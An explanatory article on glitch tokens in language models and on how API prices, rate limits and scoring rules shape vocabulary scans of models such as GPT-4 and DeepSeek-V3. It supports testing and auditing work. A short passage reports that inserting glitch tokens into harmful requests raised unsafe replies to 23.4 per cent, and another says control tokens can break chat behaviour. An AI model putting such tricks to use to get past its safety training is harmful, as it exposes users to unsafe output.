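# How API Prices, Rate Limits and Access Rules Shape Large-Scale Testing of Language Models

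## Tokens, APIs and why testers want so many queries

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of writing to continue a text by predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek run models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends text to the model and receives a reply, and the company charges a small fee. Most customers use APIs to build products, but outside researchers also use them to test the models, and some tests need hundreds of thousands of exchanges. In January 2025 one researcher worked through the list of text fragments, or tokens, that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, can read, and credited the API's low price and lack of rate limiting for making the job practical. Other providers charge more, cap usage, return less information or restrict testing in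 their terms. Such conditions can make large-scale testing by outsiders impractical or impossible, and any provider can change its conditions.

### How text becomes tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a whole number. The model receives these numbers rather than letters or words. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which the tokenizer for the GPT-4o models cuts into "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". These become the numbers 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. The tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word after it, so a word often becomes a different token when a space precedes it. The model uses each number to look up an embedding, a long list of values that training adjusts until it captures something of how the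 token is used in text.

Most tokenizers build their list of tokens by byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the list reaches the size its designers want. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces. For example, "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five tokens in GPT-3's tokenizer and six in GPT-4's. Tokens that are merged into longer ones normally stay on the list, so it contains some odd fragments.

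The finished list of tokens is called the vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, and GPT-4's, known as cl100k, has about 100,000, according to *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's later tokenizer for GPT-4o, o200k, has about 200,000, according to the blog post *Reverse Engineering the GPT-5 Tokenizer*. DeepSeek-V3's has 128,000, according to *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025). *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models (models anyone can download), with vocabularies ranging from 32,000 to 262,144 entries.

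A tester can try nearly every token in a model's vocabulary. Such complete coverage is unusual in language model testing, because nobody can try every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion prompts of just two tokens, but a short script can go through the single tokens in order, put each one into the same request and record the reply. A few tokens are hard to test this way. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, set aside tokens that hold only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text.

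### Glitch tokens

The best-known token-level faults were found by accident. Rumbelow and Watkins were clustering the embeddings of GPT-2 and a related open model, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), and the same odd strings kept appearing nearest the cluster centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute". Other strings drew evasions, insults or the spelling of an unrelated word. The term "glitch token" now refers to any token that a model handles wrongly, for example by failing to repeat it.

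To find the rest, Rumbelow and Watkins needed to test the whole vocabulary. ChatGPT was poorly suited to this because it offered no control over its settings and changed from day to day. They had API access to a GPT-3 model, so they put all 50,257 tokens into prompts asking it to repeat a string, and automatic matching ruled out all but a few thousand. They then tested the remainder on ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. They judged 133 of these "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly word endings such as "bsite", which ChatGPT returned as "website". By 14 February ChatGPT's behaviour had changed, apparently because OpenAI had patched it.

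Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), included a control that rules out the simplest explanation, that models have trouble with any strange string. They gave GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, a few examples of repetition and then a string to copy. It copied 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, compared with all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings. The nonsense strings break up into small, familiar tokens, whereas " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single unfamiliar token.

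The usual explanation for why a model is unfamiliar with a token in its own vocabulary is that the tokenizer and the model learned from different text. Engineers build the tokenizer first, from one sample, and then train the model on another that they have often filtered more heavily. A string that is frequent in the first sample and rare in the second enters the vocabulary, but training hardly changes its embedding. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) still gives this explanation. In the LessWrong comments on Rumbelow and Watkins's post, readers offered a plausible history for " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is the username of a prolific member of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one comment at a time. They suggested that such usernames were common enough there to become tokens, and guessed that OpenAI then dropped the comments, which were little more than numbers,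 from the training data.

Models that share a tokenizer provide better evidence. The developers of GPT-NeoX trained its tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 glitch tokens among the 993 most likely candidates. OLMo, another open model, uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer with different training data, and there they confirmed 178 of 993. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data. But OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurs in it, and the counts closely tracked the warning signs in the embeddings. Their test also confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although the two models have the same vocabulary. Testers therefore cannot assume that one model's list of glitch tokens applies to another.

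Estimates of how common they are vary with the definition:

- Land and Bartolo count a token only if the model gives it less than a 1 per cent probability when the prompt all but dictates it. They typically find 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary.
- Li and colleagues count a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or state its length. They collected 7,895 from three tokenizers with 182,517 entries in all, or about 4 per cent.
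- Tang and colleagues apply the same three tasks to their ten models and get 12 to 20 per cent.

Miscounting a token's letters is weak evidence that the token is faulty, and between 15 and 29 per cent of the tokens that Tang and colleagues flag fail on length alone. The lowest range is the better guide to severe faults.

The problem persists in newer models. The ten models include recent ones such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Tang and colleagues also list Claude Opus 5 as affected, but the post they cite, Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), describes a different behavior, in which the model invents a continuation for a prompt that breaks off after "see the below".

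The danger for users is that an ordinary-looking string can be a glitch token. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome". When asked about "fort awesome", with a space, a model correctly described an icon library for web pages, but when asked about it without the space, the model described a game about building forts. Similar strings occur in product names, database fields and computer code, where one copying error can break whatever comes after it. Tang and colleagues tested five models on 2,000 glitch tokens each, using three practical tasks: answering a question about the name, copying it and completing a code identifier. The models failed at least one task for 70.7 per cent of the tokens. When glitch tokens were inserted into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4 per cent of them. This fell to 6.1 per cent when the researchers' repair method gave the models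 the same text with most of the glitch tokens split into normal ones.

Auditors can also use these tokens as clues to how a company built its model. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2. This was consistent with a leak suggesting that Mistral had derived the model from Llama 2, and the check required only prompts.

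Finding the tokens a model mishandles takes many queries when the tester cannot see its embeddings. Land and Bartolo checked 49,575 of OLMo's tokens by prompting and confirmed 191. When they used the embeddings to select the most suspicious 2 per cent, 993 tokens, they still caught 175. A tester with only an API cannot rank tokens this way and must also test the other 48,000 or so. It helps to start with candidates from a model with the same tokenizer, as Land and Bartolo did successfully on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but this misses any tokens that only the new model mishandles. Careful testers also repeat their tests. Li and colleagues set three tasks and ran each experiment five times. Applying that design to every entry in a 100,000-token vocabulary would take 1.5 million calls.

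### What an API call contains and costs

A call to a chat model names the model, supplies one or more messages and sets options such as the maximum length of the reply. A system message contains standing instructions, and a user message contains the request itself. In the simple glitch test that Willison quotes, the system message tells the model to repeat the requested string and nothing else, and the user message supplies the token in quotation marks. The API returns the model's reply and a count of the tokens used.

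That count determines the bill. Providers charge separately for input tokens, meaning everything the customer sends, and output tokens, meaning everything the model generates, and output usually costs more. With prices quoted per million tokens, one call costs

(input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000.

In a vocabulary scan, the token under test is a small part of the token count. The instructions around it count in every query, and so does formatting that the customer never sees. OpenAI's sample code for GPT-4 and GPT-4o adds three tokens for each message and three more for the start of the reply. The count also depends on the tokenizer. A Japanese birthday greeting takes 14 tokens in GPT-3's tokenizer and 8 in GPT-4o's.

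Two technical features decide how much a tester learns from each call. The first is temperature, which controls randomness. At every step the model computes a score *z* for each entry in the vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T* is the temperature. Raising it evens out the probabilities, and lowering it concentrates them on the top-scoring token. At zero, by convention, the software always takes the top token, so the same prompt should always give the same reply, but in practice it may not. Rumbelow and Watkins got two different replies to " guiActiveUn" about equally often at temperature zero. They guessed that when several continuations have almost the same score, tiny rounding errors can change which one ranks first.

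The other feature is the log-probability, or logprob, which some APIs return for the tokens a model chose and a few of the alternatives. It is the natural logarithm of the token's probability, so a probability of 99 per cent gives about −0.01 and 1 per cent gives about −4.6. With logprobs, a tester can see not only whether the model repeated the token but how narrowly it succeeded or failed, and can apply something closer to Land and Bartolo's 1 per cent threshold.

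Money is only one constraint on the number of calls. Providers also cap the pace, in three common ways:

- **Requests per minute** limits how many calls an account may send, whatever their length. Scans consist of a great many very short calls, so they tend to reach this cap early.
- **Tokens per minute** limits the volume of text, and weighs more heavily on tests with long prompts or long replies.
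- **A concurrency limit** restricts how many calls may be in progress at once. A new call can start as soon as an old one finishes, so the pace depends on how quickly the model answers.

The first two are rate limits in the strict sense. A provider may apply several caps together, and the one a scan reaches first limits its speed.

### Probing, red teaming and audit

Probing means sending chosen inputs to a model to learn how it behaves, whatever the purpose. A linguist studying spelling and a rival company collecting replies to train its own model are both probing, and their traffic can look much alike to the provider. Red teaming is narrower. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) trace the term from warfare through cybersecurity and use it for attacks meant to expose a system's weaknesses. Their open-source tool automates such attacks on language models, with probes that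 send up to thousands of hostile prompts in a run.

An independent audit is done by people the provider neither employs nor directs. An auditor might run the same vocabulary scan as the company's own red team, using the same script. But the red team can look at the embeddings first and doesn't need to buy access, while the auditor generally has to buy it from the company being audited, at that company's price and within its limits.

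## How a whole vocabulary is scanned and the results checked

A vocabulary scan starts from the tokenizer file. A script drops the entries it cannot test, prompts the model to repeat each of the others, and saves the replies that look wrong. Someone then has to decide which of those replies reveal a fault in the model and which have a more ordinary cause. Two scans of commercial models, both run through the provider's API, illustrate the full procedure. The DeepSeek-V3 scan compared the text of each reply with the token, while an earlier scan of GPT-4 used log-probabilities.

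### The DeepSeek-V3 scan

Willison (2025) publicised this scan in a blog entry on 26 January. The researcher who ran it knew of no earlier search for glitch tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and spent about a day on it. DeepSeek publishes the tokenizer, so the researcher needed no special access to get the vocabulary.

About half of the 128,000 entries looked like gibberish, which the researcher attributed to the large share of Chinese in the training data. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, a Chinese character normally takes three bytes. Byte-pair encoding can merge bytes across the boundary between two characters, creating a token with a partial character that no program can display. The researcher removed every entry with nonstandard characters, leaving 70,698.

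The script sent each remaining token to the chat API twice, making 141,396 calls before any retries. Both prompts asked the model to repeat the token, but their formatting differed slightly so that a quirk of one format would not hide a fault. The script saved every token that drew an unexpected reply. The researcher credited DeepSeek with making this "dirt cheap" and imposing no rate limit.

The researcher did the rest by hand, first discarding replies in which the model had only added a backslash, added or dropped a space, or refused to repeat a slur. The researcher then grouped the remaining tokens roughly by appearance and tried them one at a time in other prompts. The write-up lists faults but gives no total, so it shows little about how common they are. One reader commented that it offers no evidence that DeepSeek-V3 has more or fewer glitch tokens than GPT or Llama models.

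Many tokens in the catalogue are fragments that occur only inside a longer string. For others, the model returned substitutes with a recognisable theme. It replaced "everydaycalculation" with names such as "percentcalc" and "VisualFractions", and "SetSavedPoint" with "SetValue" or "SerializeField", terms from the Unity game engine. Some tokens had no stable substitute. The model treated " Nameeee" as an emoji, an odd symbol or an acronym containing an M, but was more likely to treat it as a word when the prompt gave some context. It sometimes copied "MentionsView" correctly, and at other times wrote "Mendeley" or nothing.

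A large group of these tokens came from Cebuano and other languages of the Philippines. "Kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", produced "°C" and "temperature", perhaps because Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word to describe temperatures. A few tokens, including "Kapunoang" and "referentziak", produced the same few default replies, and the researcher guessed that they had almost never appeared in the model's training data. The control tokens that mark the start and end of a text or of the model's reasoning also caused abnormal output. The reasoning markers did so only with r1, DeepSeek's reasoning model built on V3. V3 itself handled the end-of-reasoning marker normally.

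Some of this carried over to a later release, DeepSeek-V3-0324. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports, for example, that the model returned "saysay" when asked to repeat "Azalera" and counted three letters in "Kapunoang", which has nine.

### The GPT-4 scan

A scan can also use the log-probabilities of the replies, rather than their text, to flag tokens. *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) scanned GPT-4's vocabulary, cl100k, with the system message "Repeat user message exactly" and a user message that held only the token being tested. It set the temperature to zero and limited the reply to one token, since a model normally needs only one step to copy a token. OpenAI's API returned the five most likely tokens for that step with their log-probabilities.

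For most of the vocabulary the model was nearly certain. The top token had an average probability of 97.85 per cent and led the second by 96.15 percentage points. Waligóra flagged a token if its five probabilities, *p*₁ to *p*₅ in descending order, met any of three conditions:

- **High entropy:** −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ is above 1.0. Entropy is close to zero when one token takes almost all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out.
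- **A heavy tail:** 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ is above 0.1, which means that more than 10 per cent of the probability lies outside the top five.
- **A narrow lead:** *p*₁ − *p*₂ is below 0.5.

Each condition catches a pattern that the other two can miss. If two tokens have 55 and 45 per cent of the probability, the entropy of 0.69 and the empty tail both pass, but the lead of 0.10 is too small. If one token has 85 per cent and the next four have 1 per cent each, the lead and the entropy pass, but the tail of 0.11 is too large. If one token has 65 per cent and the next four have 10, 8, 7 and 5 per cent, the lead and the tail pass, but the entropy of 1.05 is too high.

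Waligóra then ran the same prompt ten more times for each flagged token, at a temperature of 1.0. At zero, the ten replies would mostly be identical, but at 1.0 they vary in proportion to the model's probabilities. Waligóra confirmed a token as anomalous if any of the ten replies differed from the token, ignoring spaces and capital letters, and called the anomaly major if most of them differed.

The thresholds flagged 1,621 tokens. The repeats confirmed 478 of them as anomalies, 413 major and 65 minor. The other 1,143, about 70 per cent, were false positives. The minor anomalies looked like typing errors, such as "_DEFAULT" for "_EDEFAULT". The major ones could be incoherent. When Waligóra asked the model to explain "useRal", it misread the string as "render", "rPid", "reland" or "redirectToRoute" on different runs, at temperatures of 0.2 to 0.4. In another test, Waligóra named the function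 in a short C program "atrigesimal" and asked what the program would print. The model gave the right output, 42, but called the function by five different wrong names in a single reply.

The false positives had two sources. Some flagged tokens came back correct ten times out of ten. In other cases, the model split its probability among variants of the same string, such as "project" after a tab, "project" after a space, and "PROJECT". Under the thresholds, these count as three competing answers, although a human reader would accept any of them.

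Confirmation removes false alarms cheaply because it applies only to the flagged tokens. The whole job cost $24.39 and took about 20 hours. But ten repeats leave some uncertainty. If the model miscopies a token with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* replies is wrong is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With ten replies per token, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 89 per cent if the token fails a fifth of the time, 40 per cent if it fails a twentieth of the time and about 10 per cent if it fails once in a hundred. Ten clean replies are therefore good evidence against a severe fault but not against an occasional one, and the number of minor anomalies a scan finds depends partly on how many times it tests each token.

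The thresholds measure only confidence, so the method can also miss tokens that the model gets wrong with high confidence. A token that the model turns into the same wrong word almost every time would have low entropy, a small tail and a wide lead, so it would never reach the confirmation stage. Also comparing the top prediction with the token would catch these cases at no extra cost. The DeepSeek scan made that comparison but did not measure near misses.

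### Errors that a scan can make

#### The prompt changes the token

A scan can pass a faulty token that the model never received, because the text around a string affects how the tokenizer splits it. A reader of the DeepSeek write-up gave the example of "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT", which is one token on its own but becomes five between quotation marks: the opening mark joined to the underscore, "POST", "SU", "PERSCRIPT" and the closing mark. If the model copies these pieces correctly, the scan records a pass, even though the model treated the token as the symbol "^" every time the reader tried it.

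Adding a space can change how a string is split into tokens. "atrigesimal" is a single token in GPT-4's vocabulary, but with a space in front it splits into three and the fault disappears. Waligóra recommends adding a space as a workaround for people building products on the model, but in a scan it would hide the fault. Software between the tester and the model can also remove spaces. DeepSeek's chat website strips them from the start and end of a message, so a user can send " Nameeee" alone only through the API.

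Where the tokenizer is public, testers can run each finished prompt through it and check that the target token's ID appears in the result. Varying the text around the token also helps. Land and Bartolo used three prompts for their open-weight models. One gave a long run of identical copying examples with the token between angled quotation marks, another asked what the token meant and put it in single quotation marks, and the third repeated the token many times with nothing between the repetitions. They took the token's highest probability across the three prompts, so a bad interaction with one style of punctuation could not by itself make the token fail.

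#### A sound reply fails the comparison

The opposite error is to flag a token that the model handled well. This can happen because chat models add backslashes, drop spaces or correct capitals in their output. The number of tokens wrongly flagged depends on the scoring rule. Tang and colleagues required the repeated string to match byte for byte, whereas Waligóra ignored spaces and capitals. But many vocabularies contain tokens that differ only in a leading space, and others that consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a comparison that ignores these characters cannot test those tokens.

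Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a space after an opening quotation mark, even when the token is normal. For closed models, they therefore presented the test as a programming task. The prompt gave the model a list of "passwords" in Python code and asked it to put each on its own line without changing any. They sometimes put a label before the suspect string so that the password would not begin with a space. They found that this format avoided false positives better than others they had tried.

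Short replies can also be ambiguous. Among the replies to "_EDEFAULT", Waligóra lists "_ED", which could be an error or the first piece of a correct copy that the model was assembling from smaller tokens. The two look the same if the scan stops after one output token, so borderline cases need a second run that allows a full answer.

Refusals need their own category. When a model declines to repeat a slur, it is probably because of its safety training, so the reply doesn't show whether the model could have copied the token. The DeepSeek researcher discarded these replies, which was reasonable for a catalogue, but a count should include them with the untested tokens.

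#### The call fails

Some of GPT-4's worst tokens produced no reply to compare. For at least seven, including ".PerformLayout" and "JSGlobalScope", the API returned an empty list of probabilities. Others triggered a "bad request" error, so Waligóra had to write a loop to catch the error and retry. Waligóra took the errors as a sign that OpenAI's servers had trouble processing anomalous output.

A script that skips failed calls without recording them would lose these tokens, which are among the most interesting. Calls also fail because of dropped connections and overloaded servers, so a single failure doesn't show that a token is a glitch. Testers can separate most of these cases by retrying, especially if they alternate the suspect token with an ordinary word. If the token keeps failing over several attempts while the ordinary word goes through, the error probably has something to do with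 the token.

#### The result does not come back

On the second pass through DeepSeek-V3, the Cebuano token "Espesye" produced a reply odd enough for the researcher to single out, but the reply never recurred. The model gave uncertain answers about the word's meaning but could usually write it. DeepSeek-V3 and r1 also tend to repeat a short sequence endlessly, sometimes when the conversation contains no glitch token. A single looping reply is therefore weak evidence that the token before it is a glitch token.

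Some results fail to replicate because of random sampling or near-ties between tokens, and others may fail because the provider changed the model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect such changes using "border inputs", prompts for which the model has more than one top output token. Even a small change to the model can shift the balance between those outputs, so a tester can detect it by sending the same prompts again later and comparing the replies. They found border inputs easily for most of the endpoints they tried, and their method cost a thirtieth as much as existing ones. A tester could send a few of these prompts before and after a vocabulary scan to check whether the model changed in between.

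#### The scan misses faulty tokens

Confirmation runs show how many tokens were wrongly flagged, but not how many glitch tokens the first pass missed. To estimate that, a tester can draw a random sample of the tokens that passed and test them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If none of *n* sampled tokens is faulty, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate among the tokens that passed is below 3/*n*.

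The sample has to be large. The GPT-4 scan left about 98,600 tokens unflagged. Finding no misses in a sample of 300 would put the miss rate below 1 per cent, but 1 per cent of 98,600 is 986 tokens, twice as many as the scan confirmed. Finding none in a sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to about 99 tokens.

### Why recent scans disagree

Researchers have since scanned many newer models, mostly by downloading the weights and running them on their own hardware. Tang and colleagues ran the largest scan, covering ten vocabularies with 1.84 million entries in all. The number of glitch tokens they found depends on which tasks are counted. In Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model with 248,320 entries, 16,884 tokens (6.8 per cent) fail the repetition task. Including spelling failures raises the total to 23,706, and adding wrong letter counts raises it to 29,451 (11.9 per cent). Across the ten models, only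 55 per cent of the tokens they call glitches fail at repetition.

Even 6.8 per cent is far above the 0.1 to 1 per cent that Land and Bartolo typically found. Tang and colleagues used one prompt for each task, demanded an exact match and kept tokens that hold only part of a character, and each of these choices tends to raise the count. They also ran every test at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the same prompt always gives the same result, but a differently worded prompt might flag different tokens.

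Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, consider a single repetition prompt too fragile for this reason. They call a token a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it under all three of their templates. The DeepSeek researcher instead saved any token that misbehaved in either of two formats. If a harmless quirk spoiled 3 per cent of replies at random, saving every token that failed in either format would produce about 4,180 false alarms over 70,698 tokens, while requiring failure in both would produce about 64. Real quirks tend to affect the same token in both formats, so the actual difference would be smaller. The looser rule is acceptable for a first pass if a strict confirmation follows, but a published count needs the strict rule.

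Three teams have tested versions of the same two models, and their results show the combined effect of these choices.

| Study | Rule for counting a token | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% under all three prompts | 20 of 639 tested | 53 of 637 tested |
| Wu and colleagues | Wrong top prediction under all three prompts | 532 of 2,000 tested | 302 of 2,000 tested |
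| Fan and colleagues | Wrong reply to one prompt | 4,743 of 31,771 tested | 1,020 in the filtered vocabulary |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the first two studies used the model's internals to pick out suspicious tokens and tested only those, and the second and third used chat-tuned versions of the models. Still, 20 and 4,743 are both published counts of glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B, and both are hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to count them. Which of the two models has more glitch tokens also depends on the study. Mistral has more than twice as many as Llama by Land and Bartolo's rule, but less than a quarter as many by Fan and colleagues' rule.

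### What "exhaustive" leaves out

Scans described as covering a whole vocabulary usually exclude some entries first. Fan and colleagues removed 229 of Llama 2's 32,000 entries, or 0.7 per cent: 3 control tokens, 2 that do not decode to text and 224 that the tokenizer never produces. They identified the last group by converting each token to text and back, then checking whether the token number stayed the same. The scan loses little by excluding these entries, because a user who can send only text will never trigger a token that no text produces.

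The DeepSeek filter was much broader and removed 57,302 entries (45 per cent of the vocabulary), including most of the Chinese ones. A reader pointed out that most of the removed entries would have been readable if the researcher had run them through the tokenizer's decoder. Such vocabulary files write each byte as a separate stand-in character, so anything outside basic Latin script looks garbled. One entry that appeared as a long string of accented letters was a row of dashes followed by two line breaks. The filter removed many whole Chinese words along with the broken characters, so the scan cannot show how well a Chinese company's model handles Chinese tokens. The researcher acknowledged this and left the Chinese tokens to others.

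Leaving some tokens out of a scan for what look like technical reasons can also hide real behaviour. Tokenizers split rare characters into pieces, so a token that holds part of a character can reach the model in ordinary text. In the DeepSeek write-up, filling a conversation with control tokens made the model stop acting as a chatbot and continue text like a model without chat training. The researcher later got the same effect with shorter prompts made of regular glitch tokens, an effect that a scan of one token at a time would not have revealed.

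Single-token scans test each token alone, so they miss faults in combinations of normal tokens. For example, the prompt "see the below", from *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, consists of common words, so a scan could test all of a model's tokens without finding the fault. Calling a scan "exhaustive" is accurate only if its limits are stated, for example "every token that survives decoding and re-encoding, alone, in two prompt formats".

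### A checklist for judging a scan

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* deals with a different problem, that of identifying the model behind an API, but its advice applies here. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) recommends fixing thresholds in advance, keeping some data untouched for a final test, repeating observations over time and reporting how much the method could observe. It also separates a measurement that gives no information from one that shows a difference. Together with the errors described above, this suggests ten questions to ask of a published scan:

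1. Which version of the model did the tester use, on what dates and at what temperature, and was reasoning switched on?
2. How many entries does the vocabulary have, how many did the tester send, and what rule removed the rest?
3. Did the tester check that each target was still a single token inside the finished prompt?
4. How many prompt formats did the scan use, and does a token count as faulty if it fails in one or only if it fails in all?
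5. Does a reply still match if it differs in spaces, capitals or backslashes?
6. Do refusals, API errors and empty replies have their own categories, or do they disappear into the passes and failures?
7. Did the tester fix the thresholds before seeing the results, and try them on tokens set aside for the purpose?
8. How many tokens did the first pass flag, how many survived confirmation, and how many repeats did each one get?
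9. Did the tester put ordinary words and a random sample of unflagged tokens through the same confirmation?
10. Are the prompts and raw replies public, so that someone else can score them under a different rule or run them again on a later version?

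## Counting the queries and pricing them

A tester can estimate most of the cost of a scan before sending the first call. The vocabulary has a known size, the tester writes the prompts in advance, and the API accepts a cap on the length of each reply. The full budget is

queries × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000 + confirmation + grading + reading.

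"Queries" is the number of different prompts, "repeats" is how many times the tester sends each one, and prices are per million tokens. Confirmation is the cost of rerunning suspicious cases. Grading is the cost of having a second model judge the replies when comparing strings is not enough. Reading is the cost of the time people spend on the results, and it is often the largest item in a cheap scan.

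Waligóra's scan of GPT-4 offers a check on the formula, because the paper gives the cost of each stage. The first pass sent about 100,000 tokens, one per call, for $19.00, or $0.00019 a call. Each call used about 16 input tokens for the instruction, the target token and the chat formatting, and one output token for the reply. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, then cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so the formula also gives $0.00019 a call.

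The confirmation stage cost $5.39 for 16,210 calls, or $0.00033 each. Waligóra probably allowed longer replies at this stage, since about five extra output tokens per call would explain the higher price.

Confirmation adds few calls only if the first pass flags few tokens. Waligóra flagged 1.6 per cent of the vocabulary and repeated each flagged token ten times, which added 16 per cent to the number of calls. If a looser rule flagged 12 per cent, the low end of the range that Tang and colleagues report, ten repeats would add 120 per cent. In that case, a tester can first repeat each flagged token two or three times, drop those that pass, and save the ten repeats for the rest.

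### One scan at current prices

OpenAI's recent vocabularies have about 200,000 tokens. Suppose each call uses 25 input tokens, including instructions and formatting, and 5 output tokens. One pass through the vocabulary, with one call per token, then uses 5 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

OpenAI sells its GPT-6 models in several grades, from Luna, the cheapest, through Sol to Astra, the most capable. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the Luna price below, and the other prices are the ones OpenAI listed in late November 2026. The half-price column applies to requests that don't need an immediate response.

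| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One scan | At half price | At full price, with 200 reasoning tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1 | $0.50 | $21 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $20 | $10 | $420 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $80 | $40 | $1,680 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $100 | $50 | $2,100 |

The two GPT-6.2 prices were still current on 4 December, according to OpenAI's *Compare models*.

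Reasoning makes the largest difference to these bills. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the customer pays for the working as output. When V3 and R1 were current, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* stated that the reasoning model's output count included all of its working, at the same price as the answer. On GPT-6 Astra, each reasoning token per reply adds $10 to the cost of the scan. The figure of 200 reasoning tokens per reply is an assumption. Copying an ordinary word may take fewer, while a glitch token that confuses the model may take many more.

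Testers can avoid this cost with some models. DeepSeek's V4 models reason by default but also have a mode without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's lowest reasoning setting is "low", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Capping the reply at one token, as Waligóra did, can fail on a model that always reasons, because the reasoning may use up the allowance before the answer begins.

The tester can replace the assumption with a measurement by running a small pilot. Testing 200 randomly chosen tokens, a thousandth of the vocabulary, on GPT-6 Astra would cost about $2 even with 200 reasoning tokens per reply. The tester can then multiply the pilot's bill by 1,000 to estimate the cost of the full scan.

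#### Discounts for waiting

A scan is rarely urgent, and providers charge less for work that can wait. With OpenAI's Batch service, the tester submits many requests together, collects the replies later and pays half the standard price. Flex, a slower service for individual calls, also costs half, but OpenAI is winding it down and will not add it to new models. For several current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also takes 30 per cent off background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40 per cent off those that can wait up to eight. The $80 scan of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $56 with the two-hour limit, $48 with the eight-hour limit and $40 as a batch.

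In the early September 2026 version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, off-peak calls cost half as much as peak calls. Peak hours were 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. These make up only 35 of the 168 hours in a week, and a script that pauses during them would always get the lower price.

Providers also charge less for input that the model has recently processed and that they keep in a cache. OpenAI's billing formula has a separate term for these tokens, which cost $0.40 per million instead of $8 on GPT-6.2 Astra. A vocabulary scan saves little from this because its prompts are short. But a test that asks 10,000 questions about the same 2,000-token document sends 20 million input tokens for the document alone, which cost $160 at the full price and about $8 from the cache.

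### Grading and reading

A vocabulary scan needs no grading model, since a script can compare the reply with the token. A test for dangerous advice or political bias usually does need one. Suppose the grader reads 900 tokens per case, including its instructions, the question and the reply, and writes a 10-token verdict. Grading 20,000 replies would then cost $1.90 on GPT-6 Luna and $152 on GPT-6.2 Astra, not counting any reasoning tokens. If the model under test is cheap and the grader is expensive, grading can make up most of the bill. People also need to check a sample of the verdicts, because the grader's mistakes become errors in the results.

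Human time can cost far more than the API calls. If a person spends half a minute on each token, reviewing the 1,621 tokens that Waligóra's first pass flagged would take about 13.5 hours. At $30 an hour, that would cost about $405, almost 17 times the whole API bill of $24.39. Only 478 tokens remained after confirmation, and reviewing them would take about four hours and cost about $120. On these assumptions, the confirmation calls cost $5.39 and saved about $285 in reading time.

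Reading time also limits how loose a scan's rules can be. Tang and colleagues found 16,884 tokens that Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat. Reading them all at half a minute each would take 141 hours, so in practice a tester would read a random sample and sort the rest by script.

### Where exhaustive testing ends

Testing single tokens is cheap, but testing combinations quickly becomes expensive. DeepSeek-V3's 128,000 tokens form about 16.4 billion ordered pairs (128,000²). Order matters because a model may handle "A B" correctly but not "B A".

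DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, sold at times in November for $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (2026). At those prices, a call with the same 25 input and 5 output tokens costs $0.00000675. The 128,000 single tokens would cost 86 cents, all the pairs about $110,000 and all the triples about $14 billion. A company or government might pay for the pairs if it had a strong reason. Nobody will pay for the triples, which would still cost $7 billion with a half-price batch discount.

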